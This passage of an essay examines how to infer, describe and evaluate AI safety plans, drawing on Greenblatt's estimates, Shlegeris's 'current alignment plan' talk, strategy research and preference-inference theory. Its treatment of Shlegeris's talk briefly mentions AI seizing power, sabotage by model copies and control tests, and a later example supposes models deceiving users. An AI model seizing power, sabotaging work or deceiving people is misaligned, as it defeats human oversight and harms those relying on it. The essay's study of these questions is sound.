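To turn the estimates into advice, a funder would also need to know how much it costs to increase political will. A campaign that raises the chance of Plan A's conditions by one percentage point and lowers the chance of Plan D's by the same amount would reduce the overall risk by 0.38 points. The same money might instead pay for technical work that cuts the risk under Plan D from 45% to 44%. If Plan D's conditions have a 60% chance, that work would reduce the overall risk by 0.6 points and be the better use of the money. A campaign twice as effective would reduce the risk by 0.76 points, making it the better choice. *The current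 bottleneck is political will* may be right to put politics first, but Greenblatt's estimates aren't enough to establish that without the costs.

Greenblatt is also one of *AI 2040*'s six named authors, though that scenario uses the letters somewhat differently. According to Timewell, its Plan B is to sabotage China's AI development, Plan C is to spend some of America's lead on safety, Plan D is to race at full speed, and Plan S is to halt indefinitely. Describing these alternatives lets critics compare the plans fairly. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* notes that the scenario's postscript asks for this comparison, and warns against judging the plan by a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody faces hard choices.

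The list of rivals may still be too short. A reader of the announcement pointed out that it omits a government takeover of the AI companies, which the reader thought American law already allows and expected to appeal to candidates competing to look tough on AI. If so, Plan A has not yet been compared with one of its more realistic alternatives. One of its authors was also unsure that it is better than the rivals on the list, saying in a forum discussion of the scenario that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

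The same discussion contains a dispute about which drawbacks are acceptable. By the figures in Rodriguez and Cox, the first inspection hardware would cost only single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But one critic in the AI Futures Project thread argued that control of data centres would fail if somebody published a method for training dangerous AI on modest hardware, and so wanted to stop researchers from sharing new findings. One of the authors replied that such a ban would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and companies' safety arguments. Others would object that it would slow research drastically, but the critic regarded that as most of the benefit. The critic put the chance of extinction or loss of human control at 98% if the labs carried on as before, and anyone who believes that will object to very few delays.

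It is easy to misjudge a plan's chance of success when the plan has many steps. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's safety plan of April 2025 depends, and argues that the plan fails if any one of them does. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the plan would have a 43% chance of success. At 80% each, it would have a 17% chance. Having several ways to complete a step makes success more likely. A step with three independent routes, each with a 50% chance of working, would succeed 87.5% of the time. Real conditions are seldom independent, so these figures probably understate the chances of long chains and overstate the benefit of backup routes, but a plan can still be much less likely to succeed than any one of its steps.

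A plan's chance of success also has to be compared with the chance of success without it. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* uses the word "playbook" because "plan" suggests that people will almost certainly fail unless they meet several difficult goals. Its author thinks there is a fair chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field barely grows. If so, a plan should be judged only by how much it raises that chance.

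### "The current alignment plan"

In a 2023 talk titled "The current alignment plan", Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, presented his favourite plan for aligning very powerful AI. He told his audience that Oliver Habryka had complained that the title made the plan sound more like a consensus than it was. Shlegeris expected little disagreement with his claims from people who do empirical alignment research out of concern about AI takeover, but a lot more from users of the Alignment Forum.

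The talk concerned an imaginary company, Magma, that is about to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. If Magma does nothing with its AI, somebody else's system may cause a catastrophe, but if it uses its AI as fully as possible, that AI may seize power.

Shlegeris began with a version of the plan that he called "entirely descriptive", in which a company that wanted to make as much money as possible would train a model on a vast amount of internet text and then adjust it towards answers that people like. This was really a forecast of what companies would do if such AI were about to arrive. He then added improvements, recommending that Magma use other AI systems to help check the model's answers, stage fake opportunities to seize power to see whether the model takes them, and train models to report sabotage by other copies of themselves.

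The improvements were recommendations, but Shlegeris also expected companies to adopt many of them because they are fairly obvious. He therefore told the audience that he would blend prescriptive and descriptive talk. If companies don't adopt the obvious improvements, the forecast is wrong but the advice may still be good, and a listener who treats both as "the plan" will find it hard to tell which has failed. Shlegeris admitted later in the talk that a company might not behave reasonably.

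In a preface to the posted transcript, he wrote that he now thought there would be a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover if companies followed a plan of this kind and deployed transformative AI within ten years. He called that risk totally unacceptable, said the talk had been far too relaxed about it, and wished he had begun by saying "This is not the plan that humanity deserves."

He gave two reasons for the lapse. His estimate of the risk had once been much higher, and he spent a lot of time arguing with people who were more pessimistic than he was, so 10% to 20% had come to feel low. He also saw his job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they were in, and left it to others to keep them out of bad ones. He still thought that something riskier than his plan was likely to happen, and that it was worth getting developers to do at least as well as the plan.

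Bell, Raiffa and Tversky's division clarifies the preface. The plan is unacceptable by an ideal standard, but it may be good advice for a company already in desperate circumstances, and it is better than what Shlegeris expected companies to do. The talk mostly offered this advice, though its title suggested that the field was already following it.

The word "the" can make a description of a plan sound like a recommendation. Unlike "a plan", which can be one person's idea, "the plan" implies that there is only one and that somebody is in charge of it. Adding "current" makes it sound as though the field has already adopted it. A newcomer who hears the phrase from a well-known researcher could reasonably conclude that experts have examined the plan and found it good enough. Habryka noticed this implication and complained about it, but nobody seems to have measured how many people it misleads.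 Kovařík put the word "plan" in quotation marks, which is an easy precaution. Caution about a plan's status matters more if, as *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* warns, people might use a good plan as an excuse to call for full speed ahead.

The newcomer who proposed a centralised plan wanted the opposite effect. They wanted "THE PLAN" to be capitalised, prominent and presented as the field's official best guess, so that people would be drawn to fix its flaws. They accepted that the whole field might then rally around a mistaken framework. Calling something the plan is reasonable when a group has gone through a process of choosing it, but this field has no such process.

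### Descriptions that sort people

In October 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark published a post titled "Which side of the AI safety community are you in?" He divided the community into those who want to race to superintelligence safely, usually because they consider it inevitable, and those who don't want to race to it. This is a descriptive claim about how opinions cluster, but Tegmark also uses the title to ask each reader to pick a side.

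*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, calls the framing counterproductive, and its author prefers to talk about two plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The two are compatible, since someone can work on safety techniques at an AI company and also sign a statement calling for a halt. The author also believes, without giving figures, that Plan 2 gets much more funding, so even people with more faith in Plan 2 might do more good by giving extra money to Plan 1.

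The reply's author worries mainly about how Tegmark's question affects the people in the middle, called Type 2, who sincerely want to help and work on Plan 2 because they think a halt is unrealistic. They often share workplaces and friends with Type 3 people, who want status and have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they would do it most safely. When somebody demands to know which side they are on, Type 2 people may side with their colleagues and become less willing to support a halt in public, which they might otherwise have done without giving up much. Tegmark would then have deepened the division by describing it.

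This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The author offers it as a worry, adds that much of the sorting may already have happened, and doesn't compare opinions before and after the post. Tegmark could answer that the camps existed anyway and that people are better off knowing about them.

The discussion under the reply is more telling, because commenters used the author's own categories to sort people too. One commenter said that the people who want to race ahead because they take alignment more seriously than others do are of course Type 3, and wondered who was supposed to be sincerely Type 2. Another had talked to several people who seemed sincere, and thought that most people's views mix honest argument with bias. Within a few exchanges they were arguing about who counted as honest, although the post was meant to make people less hostile to one another.

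Publishing a description of a community's plan can also make the description less accurate. If researchers learn that they have all been relying on somebody else to solve the hardest problem, they may start working on it, and the description would then be out of date. To check whether it was right, an observer should look at what people did before they read it.

### From describing a plan to improving it

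Kovařík published his plan because he thought that describing it was the first step towards improving it. His reasoning is brief, but a fuller version might go like this:

1. The work of some alignment researchers fits a certain plan, and they rely on it to some extent.
2. As long as the plan stays unspoken, they cannot examine it together.
3. If somebody describes it accurately, they will find weak steps that they would otherwise have missed.
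4. Once they find a weak step, they are able and willing to change what they do.
5. They ought to prefer a plan that is more likely to reach a certain goal at an acceptable cost.
6. Therefore somebody should describe the plan.

If researchers' work merely happens to fit the plan, a flaw in it gives them no reason to change course.

The claim that writing a plan down exposes its weak steps has some support. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the world. But that test is for recommendations, whose authors can say what they meant, whereas a gap in a description may be the observer's omission. The newcomer sketched what the field's implicit plan seemed to be and found no step for getting every developer to adopt safety methods. The field's work may have a serious gap, or the sketch may have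 missed something, which the newcomer can check by looking for people working on the problem.

It is less certain that researchers will change course once they know about a flaw. The newcomer conceded that funding, skills and retraining make it hard to switch projects. One reader of the proposal looked at AI-Plans, a site where people post plans for others to vote on, and found only one with a score above zero. The reader took this as a sign that the community is better at criticising plans than at replacing them.

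The conclusion does not follow without the fifth premise, which is the normative one. "Improving" a plan means making it serve some goal better, and whether the goal is right cannot be inferred from what researchers do. Someone who wants superintelligence as soon as possible could accept all of Kovařík's description and improve the plan by deleting Step 1, the campaign to persuade people not to build the most dangerous kind of AI, while someone who wants more time would give that campaign more money.

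Kovařík could leave this premise unstated because nearly all his readers want to avoid a catastrophe. But they disagree about how small the risk has to be. In his preface, Shlegeris suggested that people worried about AI takeover should perhaps aim for a total risk of 1% rather than settle for about 10%. Two researchers can therefore agree on what the plan is and that it carries a 10% risk, but disagree about whether it needs improving.

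## How a plan is inferred from actions and beliefs

Kovařík found his plan by introspection, but an observer can't introspect for several hundred other people. The observer needs a procedure that others could repeat and check. There doesn't seem to be a standard one for research fields, but management scholars have a way to establish which strategy an organisation followed, and programme evaluators, who assess whether public programmes work, have ways to find out why staff expected a programme to succeed. Most of the steps below come from these two fields.

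1. Choose the group and the period.
2. List what the members did and what they conspicuously did not do.
3. Collect what they have said they believe.
4. Ask, for each action, what would have to be true for it to serve the goal.
5. Write several rival reconstructions, including one with no plan in it. A reconstruction is a written account of an implicit plan, inferred from actions and beliefs.
6. Work out what each reconstruction predicts, and check.
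7. Show the result to the people it describes.

### A chronology of actions

How an observer defines the research community can determine in advance which plan they infer. If "alignment researchers" includes the company teams that adjust models after their main training, much of the field's work consists of making current products behave better. If the term excludes those teams, a larger share of the work concerns dangers that have not yet appeared. An observer should try both definitions and distrust any plan that appears under only one.

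The best model for compiling the list of actions is the research programme that Mintzberg ran for several decades. Most of his studies follow an organisation for thirty or forty years. Six are about businesses, two are about governments, and the rest cover an architectural firm, a university and one of its professors.

The procedure has four stages. The researchers first compiled a chronology of the organisation's important actions, such as a retailer's store openings or an airline's new destinations, and of events outside it. They then looked for runs of similar actions, labelled each run a strategy, and put the strategies on one timeline to see when several changed together. Next they studied those periods of change closely, using interviews and internal reports. Finally, they used the history to answer general questions about how strategies form.

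The main advantage of this procedure is that observers study the chronology of actions before they consider intentions. They may find a pattern that no mission statement mentions, and can then ask whether anybody intended it. If they started from a mission statement, they would tend to notice the actions that fit it.

The procedure also focuses mostly on turning points. Mintzberg concluded from his studies of Volkswagen and of American policy in Vietnam that strategy forms through an interplay between a changing environment and bureaucratic momentum, with leaders mediating between the two. Momentum alone can keep people doing the same thing for years, so a long period without change is poor evidence of a plan. Their response when circumstances changed and carrying on as before became difficult is more useful evidence.

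Alignment research is too young for a forty-year study. An observer could still compare the years before and after a large change, such as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and see which projects people dropped, started or kept.

Omissions are harder to list than actions, because everybody leaves almost everything undone. An observer can learn from an omission only if the group could have done the thing and had a reason to. Suppose a team develops tests for dangerous models but never asks who would act on a bad result. The team had an obvious reason to ask and could easily have done so. Unless a policy team in the same organization is already working on the question, the testers may be assuming that somebody else will act.

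### Finding the unstated assumptions

A chronology shows what people did but not why they might have expected it to help. Government programmes present a similar problem, because a programme rests on a theory of how it will produce its results, and often nobody has written the theory down. The evaluator Frans Leeuw described three ways to recover it in *Reconstructing Program Theories* (2003).

The first is to analyse documents and interviews, which he called the policy-scientific approach. The evaluator collects statements about why the programme should work and rewrites them as "if–then" claims. The evaluator then looks for each claim's warrant, the unstated reason why the "then" would follow from the "if", and draws the claims and warrants as a chain of causes.

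Suppose a safety team at an AI company says, "We train models to help people check other models' work, because powerful AI must stay under human control." As an if–then claim, this becomes "If models help people check other models' work, then people will keep control of powerful AI." The claim needs at least three warrants. The models that help check must be honest, the company must act on what the checkers find, and companies that skip such checks must not build something dangerous first. The team stated none of these, but each is a load-bearing assumption because the plan would have to change if it proved false.

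Leeuw's strategic assessment approach brings together the people who run the programme. It has four stages: group formation, assumption surfacing, dialectical debate and synthesis. The organiser groups people who think alike, so that the groups differ as much as possible. Each group lists the assumptions behind its favoured course of action and judges how important and how certain they are. The groups then challenge one another's assumptions and try to agree on a common list.

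In the elicitation approach, the evaluator interviews individual managers, watches what they do, and maps the causes and effects they seem to have in mind. Of the three approaches, this is the closest to Argyris and Schön's distinction between the theory people profess and the one that governs their behaviour, because the evaluator can compare the map with the person's conduct.

All three approaches were designed for programmes with managers and a budget, so each needs some adjustment for a research field. Document analysis suits companies and funders, which publish safety policies and calls for proposals, but many individual researchers never explain in writing how their work is meant to help. Elicitation could fill that gap, though it is slow. In the group debate, people who spend a day reconciling their assumptions may leave with a shared theory they did not have when they arrived. That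 is useful to a manager who wants agreement, but an observer who wants to know what they believed beforehand should collect each group's list before the debate begins.

An observer looking for warrants can also easily credit researchers with better reasons than they had, so a good reconstruction separates the assumptions the researchers stated from those the observer supplied.

### Rival reconstructions and their predictions

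The imaginary team's work has more than one possible explanation. The team may want AI systems trustworthy enough to do the research needed to align their successors, an approach called automated alignment research. It may want to sell a more reliable product. Or it may have no plan and do whatever looks interesting with the models it has.

The accounts become useful when they imply different observations. The table shows what an observer would expect under each account after two possible events.

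| Reconstruction | A new model becomes able to do research with little help | Customers stop caring about the errors the method catches |
|---|---|---|
| Hand alignment research over to AI | The team quickly tries the method on alignment research itself | The work continues |
| Improve the product | Little changes unless customers want to use the model for research | The team drops the method or looks for another use customers will pay for |
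| No plan | Some members try the model on research because it is new | The work continues for as long as it stays interesting and somebody pays for it |

A change in what customers want would distinguish the product account from the other two. The observer would have to look at how the team responds to the new model to tell a planned handover from no plan. A few curious members trying it out would fit both accounts, but a decision to reorganise the team's work around it would be hard to explain without a plan.

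The "no plan" account also has to make predictions. If the observer falls back on it whenever the other accounts fail, no evidence can count against it. In Polanyi's picture of science, for instance, researchers work wherever they see the best opportunity, so their choice of topics should depend more on new methods and data than on the gaps in anyone's plan.

Holding back some of the evidence also helps. An observer could write the rival accounts from records up to the end of 2024, note what each predicts for 2025, and only then look at what happened. Otherwise, the observer can easily adjust an account until it fits everything already known.

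Before publishing the account, the observer should show it to the people it describes, who can correct factual mistakes and name projects the observer missed. Their agreement or denial is less informative, since people may accept a flattering account or reject an embarrassing one. It is more useful to ask them which step they would give up last and what they would do if that step failed.

### What the alignment field's texts can show

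The most systematic attempt to map alignment research from its writings is *Researching Alignment Research*, from 2022. Kirchner and colleagues collected papers and posts from across the field and used an algorithm to group them by the similarity of their text. They settled on five clusters, which they labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. "Agents" here are systems that act in an environment, while "tools" are systems, such as language models, that only produce an output when asked. The team also trained a classifier on the collection, which found relevant papers they had missed.

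The version the authors posted on a forum is accurately titled *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*. The clusters show which topics people wrote about, and the authors do not claim that these are the right ones. They also warn that similar texts do not imply a shared agenda. Two people may use the same vocabulary because one is trying to show that the other's method cannot work.

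A fault in the team's dataset made publications on arXiv, the server where AI researchers post papers before peer review, appear to have fallen in the most recent years. Had the team not found and corrected it, an observer might have concluded that the field was giving up on formal papers. Output was also very uneven. Six researchers were each responsible for more than 60 articles, so counting texts gives them far more weight than counting people would.

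Another problem is that no single source covers all the research. According to *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half the people in a 2022 survey considered the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment, their main place to share research. A study confined to either the forum or formal papers would therefore miss much of what was written. Either study would also miss work that stays inside companies, and research that makes AI safer but that its authors never call alignment.

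The nearest counterpart from 2025 is a review by Arb Research, which sorted the field by reading rather than with an algorithm. The review also records a "theory of change" for each research agenda, meaning an account of how the work should lead to the desired result. This is closer to a plan than a cluster is. But where researchers haven't explained their theory, the reviewers have to infer it, so an observer shouldn't treat every entry as something the researchers said.

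### Money, staff and job moves

Grant records show what funders were willing to pay for and when they changed their minds. They are good evidence of a funder's plan but weaker evidence of the recipients' plans, since researchers may describe a project in whatever terms will attract a grant. Spending inside AI companies is mostly private. Even complete accounts would be an imperfect guide to priorities, because a compute-heavy experiment can cost as much as several theorists' salaries without being more central to anyone's plan.

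Stephen McAleese estimates that policy, governance and advocacy grew from a quarter of the AI safety workforce in 2022 to about 45% in 2025. The number of technical staff doubled over the same period, so the shift looks more like newcomers going disproportionately into policy than the field abandoning its technical work. We can't tell from these figures whether the newcomers shared a strategy or went where the jobs were.

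Job moves are stronger evidence of a person's priorities than what they say, because changing jobs usually means giving something up. Organisations can make similar sacrifices, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did when it turned to policy and gave up most of the technical work it had spent years building. Moves made soon after a research setback are the most informative, because they show how the person responds to a failed step. Even then, the person may have moved for the salary or to be near family. Well-publicised resignations can also overshadow quiet arrivals, so an observer needs records of both.

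### Asking people what would have worked

An interviewer can ask about the assumptions directly. Euan McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. One question is particularly well suited to finding a plan. McLean asked people to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented AI from causing an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and then asked what the community had done.

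Eight of the 17 people mentioned technical solutions. Of those eight, five stressed thorough safety tests for the most advanced models, and four stressed ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. Seven of the 17 mentioned regulation, though two others said they were not enthusiastic about it. Six mentioned spreading a concern for safety among AI developers, four building a basic science of AI, and three slowing AI development. Many people gave more than one answer, so the groups overlap.

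McLean did not raise every topic with everyone, so the other nine people may still have thought technical solutions important. He picked people for seniority, varied opinions and backgrounds, and ease of contact, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available. Everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. He asks readers to take the results lightly. The interviews predate most of the systems people now use, so the answers record opinion in 2023 and early 2024.

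The question is also limited because it is about what would have worked, and a person can describe a route to success without following it. Someone might answer that regulation saved the world but spend every working day studying the internal structure of language models. To learn whether regulation is part of that person's plan, an interviewer would have to ask how the research helps bring regulation about, or what the person would do if no regulation came.

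Interviews are most useful when they reveal differences that a headcount would hide. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network produces its answers, was the most popular research direction, with six people in favour and two against. Neel Nanda considered it a promising bet and put it in the "big if true" category. Evan Hubinger found it hard to imagine succeeding without it, except by luck, because he thought no other method could completely rule out deception by an AI. If interpretability proved impossible, the loss would therefore be greater for Hubinger than for Nanda.

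Richard Ngo gave the best evidence for the "no plan" account. He wanted people to build good institutions for the science of AI safety and governance. When McLean asked how this would help, Ngo answered, "I can make up answers to this, but I mostly try not to". He thought that understanding helps in ways nobody can predict, and that the history of science is full of failed plans and accidental discoveries. An observer who filled in the missing steps would attribute to him the kind of plan he had declined to make up. A few of the others objected to the whole project because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time on theories of how their work will have an impact.

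Evaluators have a method for combining many partial accounts like these. Causal Map, which describes how to reconstruct a programme's theory from causal claims, notes that each piece of evidence may come from a different source and concern a different section of a longer pathway. The method works well when all the sources describe the same programme, but in a divided field it can produce a plan that nobody holds. Holly Elmore told McLean that public pressure could lead governments to act, and that governments should have emergency powers to shut down data centres. Combining her views with Hubinger's view of interpretability produces a sequence in which the public demands tests, the tests detect deception, and the government shuts down the dangerous system. Each step is a stated view or an easy inference from one, but that is no reason to think either Elmore or Hubinger holds the whole plan.

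McLean found more opposition to standard views than he had expected, and thought the field was more divided than an outsider might infer. An observer who uses his interviews should probably reconstruct separate plans for different parts of the field before trying to reconstruct one for the whole field.

### A strategy inferred from millions of papers

In the best quantitative precedent, *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues used patterns in biomedical publications to infer how scientists choose their research problems. They then asked whether another way of choosing would have produced discoveries faster.

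Rzhetsky's team treated knowledge as a network in which each point is a molecule and each link is a published relationship between two molecules. In Science 2.0's *Government funding has made scientific research incremental and conservative*, Rzhetsky explains that the team built the network by tracking how combinations of chemical names appeared in publications over time. Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative* reports that the team used more than 2 million papers and almost 300,000 patents, covering over 30,000 molecules and 30 years. The number of patents is less certain than the other figures, since Inside Science gives only 30,000.

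To turn the network into a model of choice, the team borrowed two ideas from earlier research on how scientists pick problems. Scientists care how important a molecule is, which the model measures by how many links the molecule has. They also care how difficult a problem is, which the model measures by the distance between two molecules in the network. If A and B both have a published link to C but not to each other, they are two steps apart. An experiment on A and B is a fairly safe extension of what is known, while an experiment on two molecules ten steps apart is much riskier.

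The model gives every possible pair of molecules some chance of being the next one that scientists study. Its settings determine how strongly scientists favor important molecules and avoid pairs that are far apart. Ball counts five such parameters in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*. The team looked for the settings that best matched what scientists had published, and those settings describe biomedicine's typical strategy.

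That strategy was conservative. Scientists mostly explored the neighbourhood of molecules already known to be important, and they became more conservative over time. James Evans, one of the team, told Inside Science that one would instead expect scientists to shift towards pairs of molecules that are further apart as experiments on the obvious ones bring diminishing returns.

So far the study is descriptive, and its result is what Mintzberg calls a realised strategy. Scientists could have followed it without thinking about distances in a network. The model also does not establish why they chose as they did. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* (2022) reports that discoveries accumulate faster when they combine facts that started out close together in the citation network, and interprets this as path dependence, in which earlier discoveries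 steer later ones. Scientists may therefore stay close to familiar molecules because news of distant ones reaches them late, rather than because they dislike risk. The two explanations predict much the same publications but suggest different remedies.

Evaluation begins when the team introduces a goal, which is to uncover the network with as few experiments as possible. Efficiency, as Ball explains, depends on the total number of experiments that scientists perform before they have found a given proportion of the links now known. Suppose the target is 500 links. A strategy that needs 5,000 experiments to find them uses ten experiments per link, while one that needs 2,000 uses four and is two and a half times as efficient. (These numbers only illustrate the measure.)

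Rzhetsky and colleagues simulated thousands of alternative strategies on a sample of the network. The typical strategy did well at the start, when the links around important molecules were still unexplored. It was inefficient in a mature network, where the team found alternatives that did much better by taking more risks and repeating fewer experiments. Publishing failed experiments would also have sped up discovery substantially, because a laboratory that never hears about a failure may spend months repeating it.

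The measure has limits that make the comparison less reliable. It scores every strategy on links that real scientists eventually found. If caution kept them away from whole regions of chemistry, a bolder strategy gets no credit for discoveries it would have made there, so the benefit of boldness may be larger than the simulations suggest. On the other hand, the measure counts all experiments as equally expensive, although testing two unrelated molecules may cost more than trying a small variation on earlier work. It also gives a link that is only a chemical curiosity the same value as one that becomes the basis of a new drug.

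Whether a strategy is good can depend on the goal. Rzhetsky and colleagues say that the conservative strategy probably serves scientific careers, which depend on publishing steadily. The strategy can therefore be good for each scientist but poor for science, even though the description of what scientists do is the same in both cases.

Recommendations need still more evidence. In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), Evans proposes rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs once did, or funding individual investigators rather than particular projects, so that they can spread risk across their work. Both ideas are reasonable, but the simulations compared ways of choosing experiments and did not test whether a new kind of grant would change how scientists choose.

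An observer of alignment research could copy the descriptive half of this study by replacing molecules with topics and measuring whether new papers stay close to popular topics or connect distant ones. The evaluative half would be much harder to copy. Biomedicine has decades of confirmed relationships to score a strategy against, but nobody yet has a list of the discoveries that would make very powerful AI safe.

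## Why the same actions can fit several plans

Suppose a researcher publishes a test showing that current AI models often deceive their users. She may want AI development to slow down and expect the result to alarm governments. Or she may want it to speed up and expect companies to use the test to fix the fault, which would let them sell their models more widely. Either goal, combined with the expectation that goes with it, gives her a reason to publish, so someone who knows only that she published cannot tell which goal she has.

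Travel researchers have the same problem. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences from their trips, gives the example of a person who seems to prefer staying at home but may actually lack childcare or usable transport. If the data leave out those obstacles, the method wrongly attributes the person's behaviour to preference. An observer of alignment research could similarly conclude that university groups have a plan built around small models, when they can't get access to large ones.

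Beliefs are as hard to recover as goals. An agent's behaviour only partly reveals its "world model", its picture of what causes what. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore examines which actions the agent might still take, given what the observer doesn't know about that picture. In the deception test example, an observer might safely predict that the researcher will publish a second test, but not whether she would welcome a new law.

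To infer a plan, an observer works out what would have to be true for each action to serve the goal. This procedure assumes that the observer knows the goal, so the same actions can still fit several plans.

### Three agents with the same behaviour

The ambiguity goes further than these cases suggest. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, represents the person's goals by scoring each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those goals into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. The behaviour, π, is what the person would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function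 fit the behaviour if p(R) = π.

Any goal can be made to fit any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever the goal is. Mindermann and Armstrong pick out three pairs that are especially easy to construct:

- A rational agent whose goal is to do exactly what the person does. Its reward function gives 1 to each action the person takes and 0 to all others, and its planner picks the action with the highest score.
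- An anti-rational agent with the opposite goal. Its reward function gives −1 to each action the person takes and 0 to all others, and its planner picks the action with the lowest score.
- An agent with no goal. Its reward function gives 0 to everything, and its planner carries out the behaviour regardless.

A research group that moves from theory to experiments may want to run experiments. It may instead want above all to avoid them but always choose what it wants least, or it may want nothing and run them out of habit.

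More observation doesn't help, because Mindermann and Armstrong already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The test of whether a group follows a plan is how it would respond if one of the plan's steps failed, but a rational group and an anti-rational group with the opposite goal would respond identically. The test can therefore distinguish between plans only if the observer already assumes the people involved are roughly sensible.

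When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces the behaviour needs only a few more instructions to produce any of the three pairs above, so all three are nearly as simple as a fitting pair can be.

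We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible account from its opposite. For any sensible pair (p, R), we can reverse the goal to get −R and define a new planner, −p, that reverses any goal it receives and passes the result to p. The two reversals cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The new pair fits the same behaviour with the opposite goal, and its program is only slightly longer.

Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that a sensible account is more complex than the three odd ones. Their main reason is that a sensible account has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so any particular account includes many judgements that the behaviour doesn't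 settle.

One critic replied that a sensible account could be very complicated and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. The critic added that the same reasoning would discredit physics, since a "law" that merely lists everything that happens also fits the data. This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it doesn't rule out the reversed account, which is about as simple as the sensible one, however complicated that is.

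### Assumptions that make inference possible

People often agree about one another's goals, so they must be relying on premises besides behaviour and simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong call these premises "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. "Normative" here refers to standards of rationality, and an observer needs such assumptions even for a purely descriptive account of a plan.

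The usual assumption is that people are rational apart from random errors. In the standard model, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value, so an action worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely. This rules out the anti-rational agent. But the model works badly when people make the same mistake repeatedly, because it treats repeated mistakes as evidence of a preference. If alignment researchers always underestimate how long their experiments will take, someone using the model might infer that the researchers prefer to miss deadlines.

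A young field also contains many people who are still learning what works. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about someone who begins by choosing badly and gradually improves. In one version, the learner's average loss relative to the best fixed course of action in hindsight shrinks towards zero. In the other, the learner's behaviour converges to the standard model of rationality with random errors. The paper proves guarantees for some inference methods in these settings and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This gives an observer of alignment research a reason to give recent choices more weight than early ones.

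Even if a research group were perfectly rational, several goals would fit its actions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions one further condition that would identify the reward function exactly. The observer must know of a way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation, so that other rewards can be measured against it. For a research group, that would be a course of action the observer knows to be worth nothing to the group in any circumstances, and it is hard to think of one.

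It is probably most useful to assume that people are mostly honest about their goals, even if they are often wrong about their plans. A researcher who says she wants to prevent a catastrophe may misjudge whether her work helps, but few people spend years pretending to have that goal. The assumption is less reliable for organisations that raise money by stating their goals.

How much an observer has to assume also depends on the purpose of the account. *preferences as an instinctive stance* contrasts two reasons for treating something as though it had desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a way to predict what it will do, while a "preference stance" is a way to find out what it wants in order to satisfy it. An account that reverses a group's goal can still predict the group's behaviour well, but it would be disastrous for a funder who wanted to help the group succeed.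 Mindermann and Armstrong note that without assumptions about rationality, the funder has no safe choice, because whatever the funder does, some goal that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half the maximum possible.

### An example with numbers

An observer who assumes that people are roughly sensible can compare the remaining explanations by how well each predicts what the group does. The following example is invented. A group moves staff from theory to experiments on current models, and the observer considers three possible reasons:

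- The group expects AI systems to do the later research, and needs to learn how to supervise them.
- The group expects today's methods to scale, meaning that they will still work on much more capable systems.
- Funders reward experiments.

The observer starts out thinking the three explanations are equally likely. The observer gives the move a 60% chance of happening under each of the first two and a 70% chance under the funding explanation. To apply Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the move under that explanation, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 100%. The equal starting probabilities cancel out, leaving a total of 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.9. Each of the first two explanations gets 0.6/1.9, or about 32%, and funding gets 0.7/1.9, or about 37%. All three started at about 33%, so the observer has learned almost nothing about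 which one is right.

The observer then finds that the group has been writing detailed specifications of research tasks for AI systems to carry out. The group would have a 50% chance of doing this if it expects AI to do the later research, but a 10% chance under either of the other explanations.

| Explanation | Chance of the move | Probability after the move | Chance of the task specifications | Probability after both |
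|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do the later research | 0.6 | 32% | 0.5 | 70% |
| Today's methods will scale | 0.6 | 32% | 0.1 | 14% |
| Funding rewards it | 0.7 | 37% | 0.1 | 16% |

The products are now 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, which add up to 0.43. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column.

The task specifications are informative because they are five times as likely under one explanation as under the others. The staff move is equally likely under both expectations about AI, so it cannot distinguish between them. If the observer learned of nine more such moves, all with the same cause but otherwise independent, and had no task specifications, the probability of the funding explanation would rise to about 70%, and the two expectations about AI would still be tied at about 15% each. An observer can therefore collect much evidence about a field's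 change of direction without learning which plan, if any, explains it.

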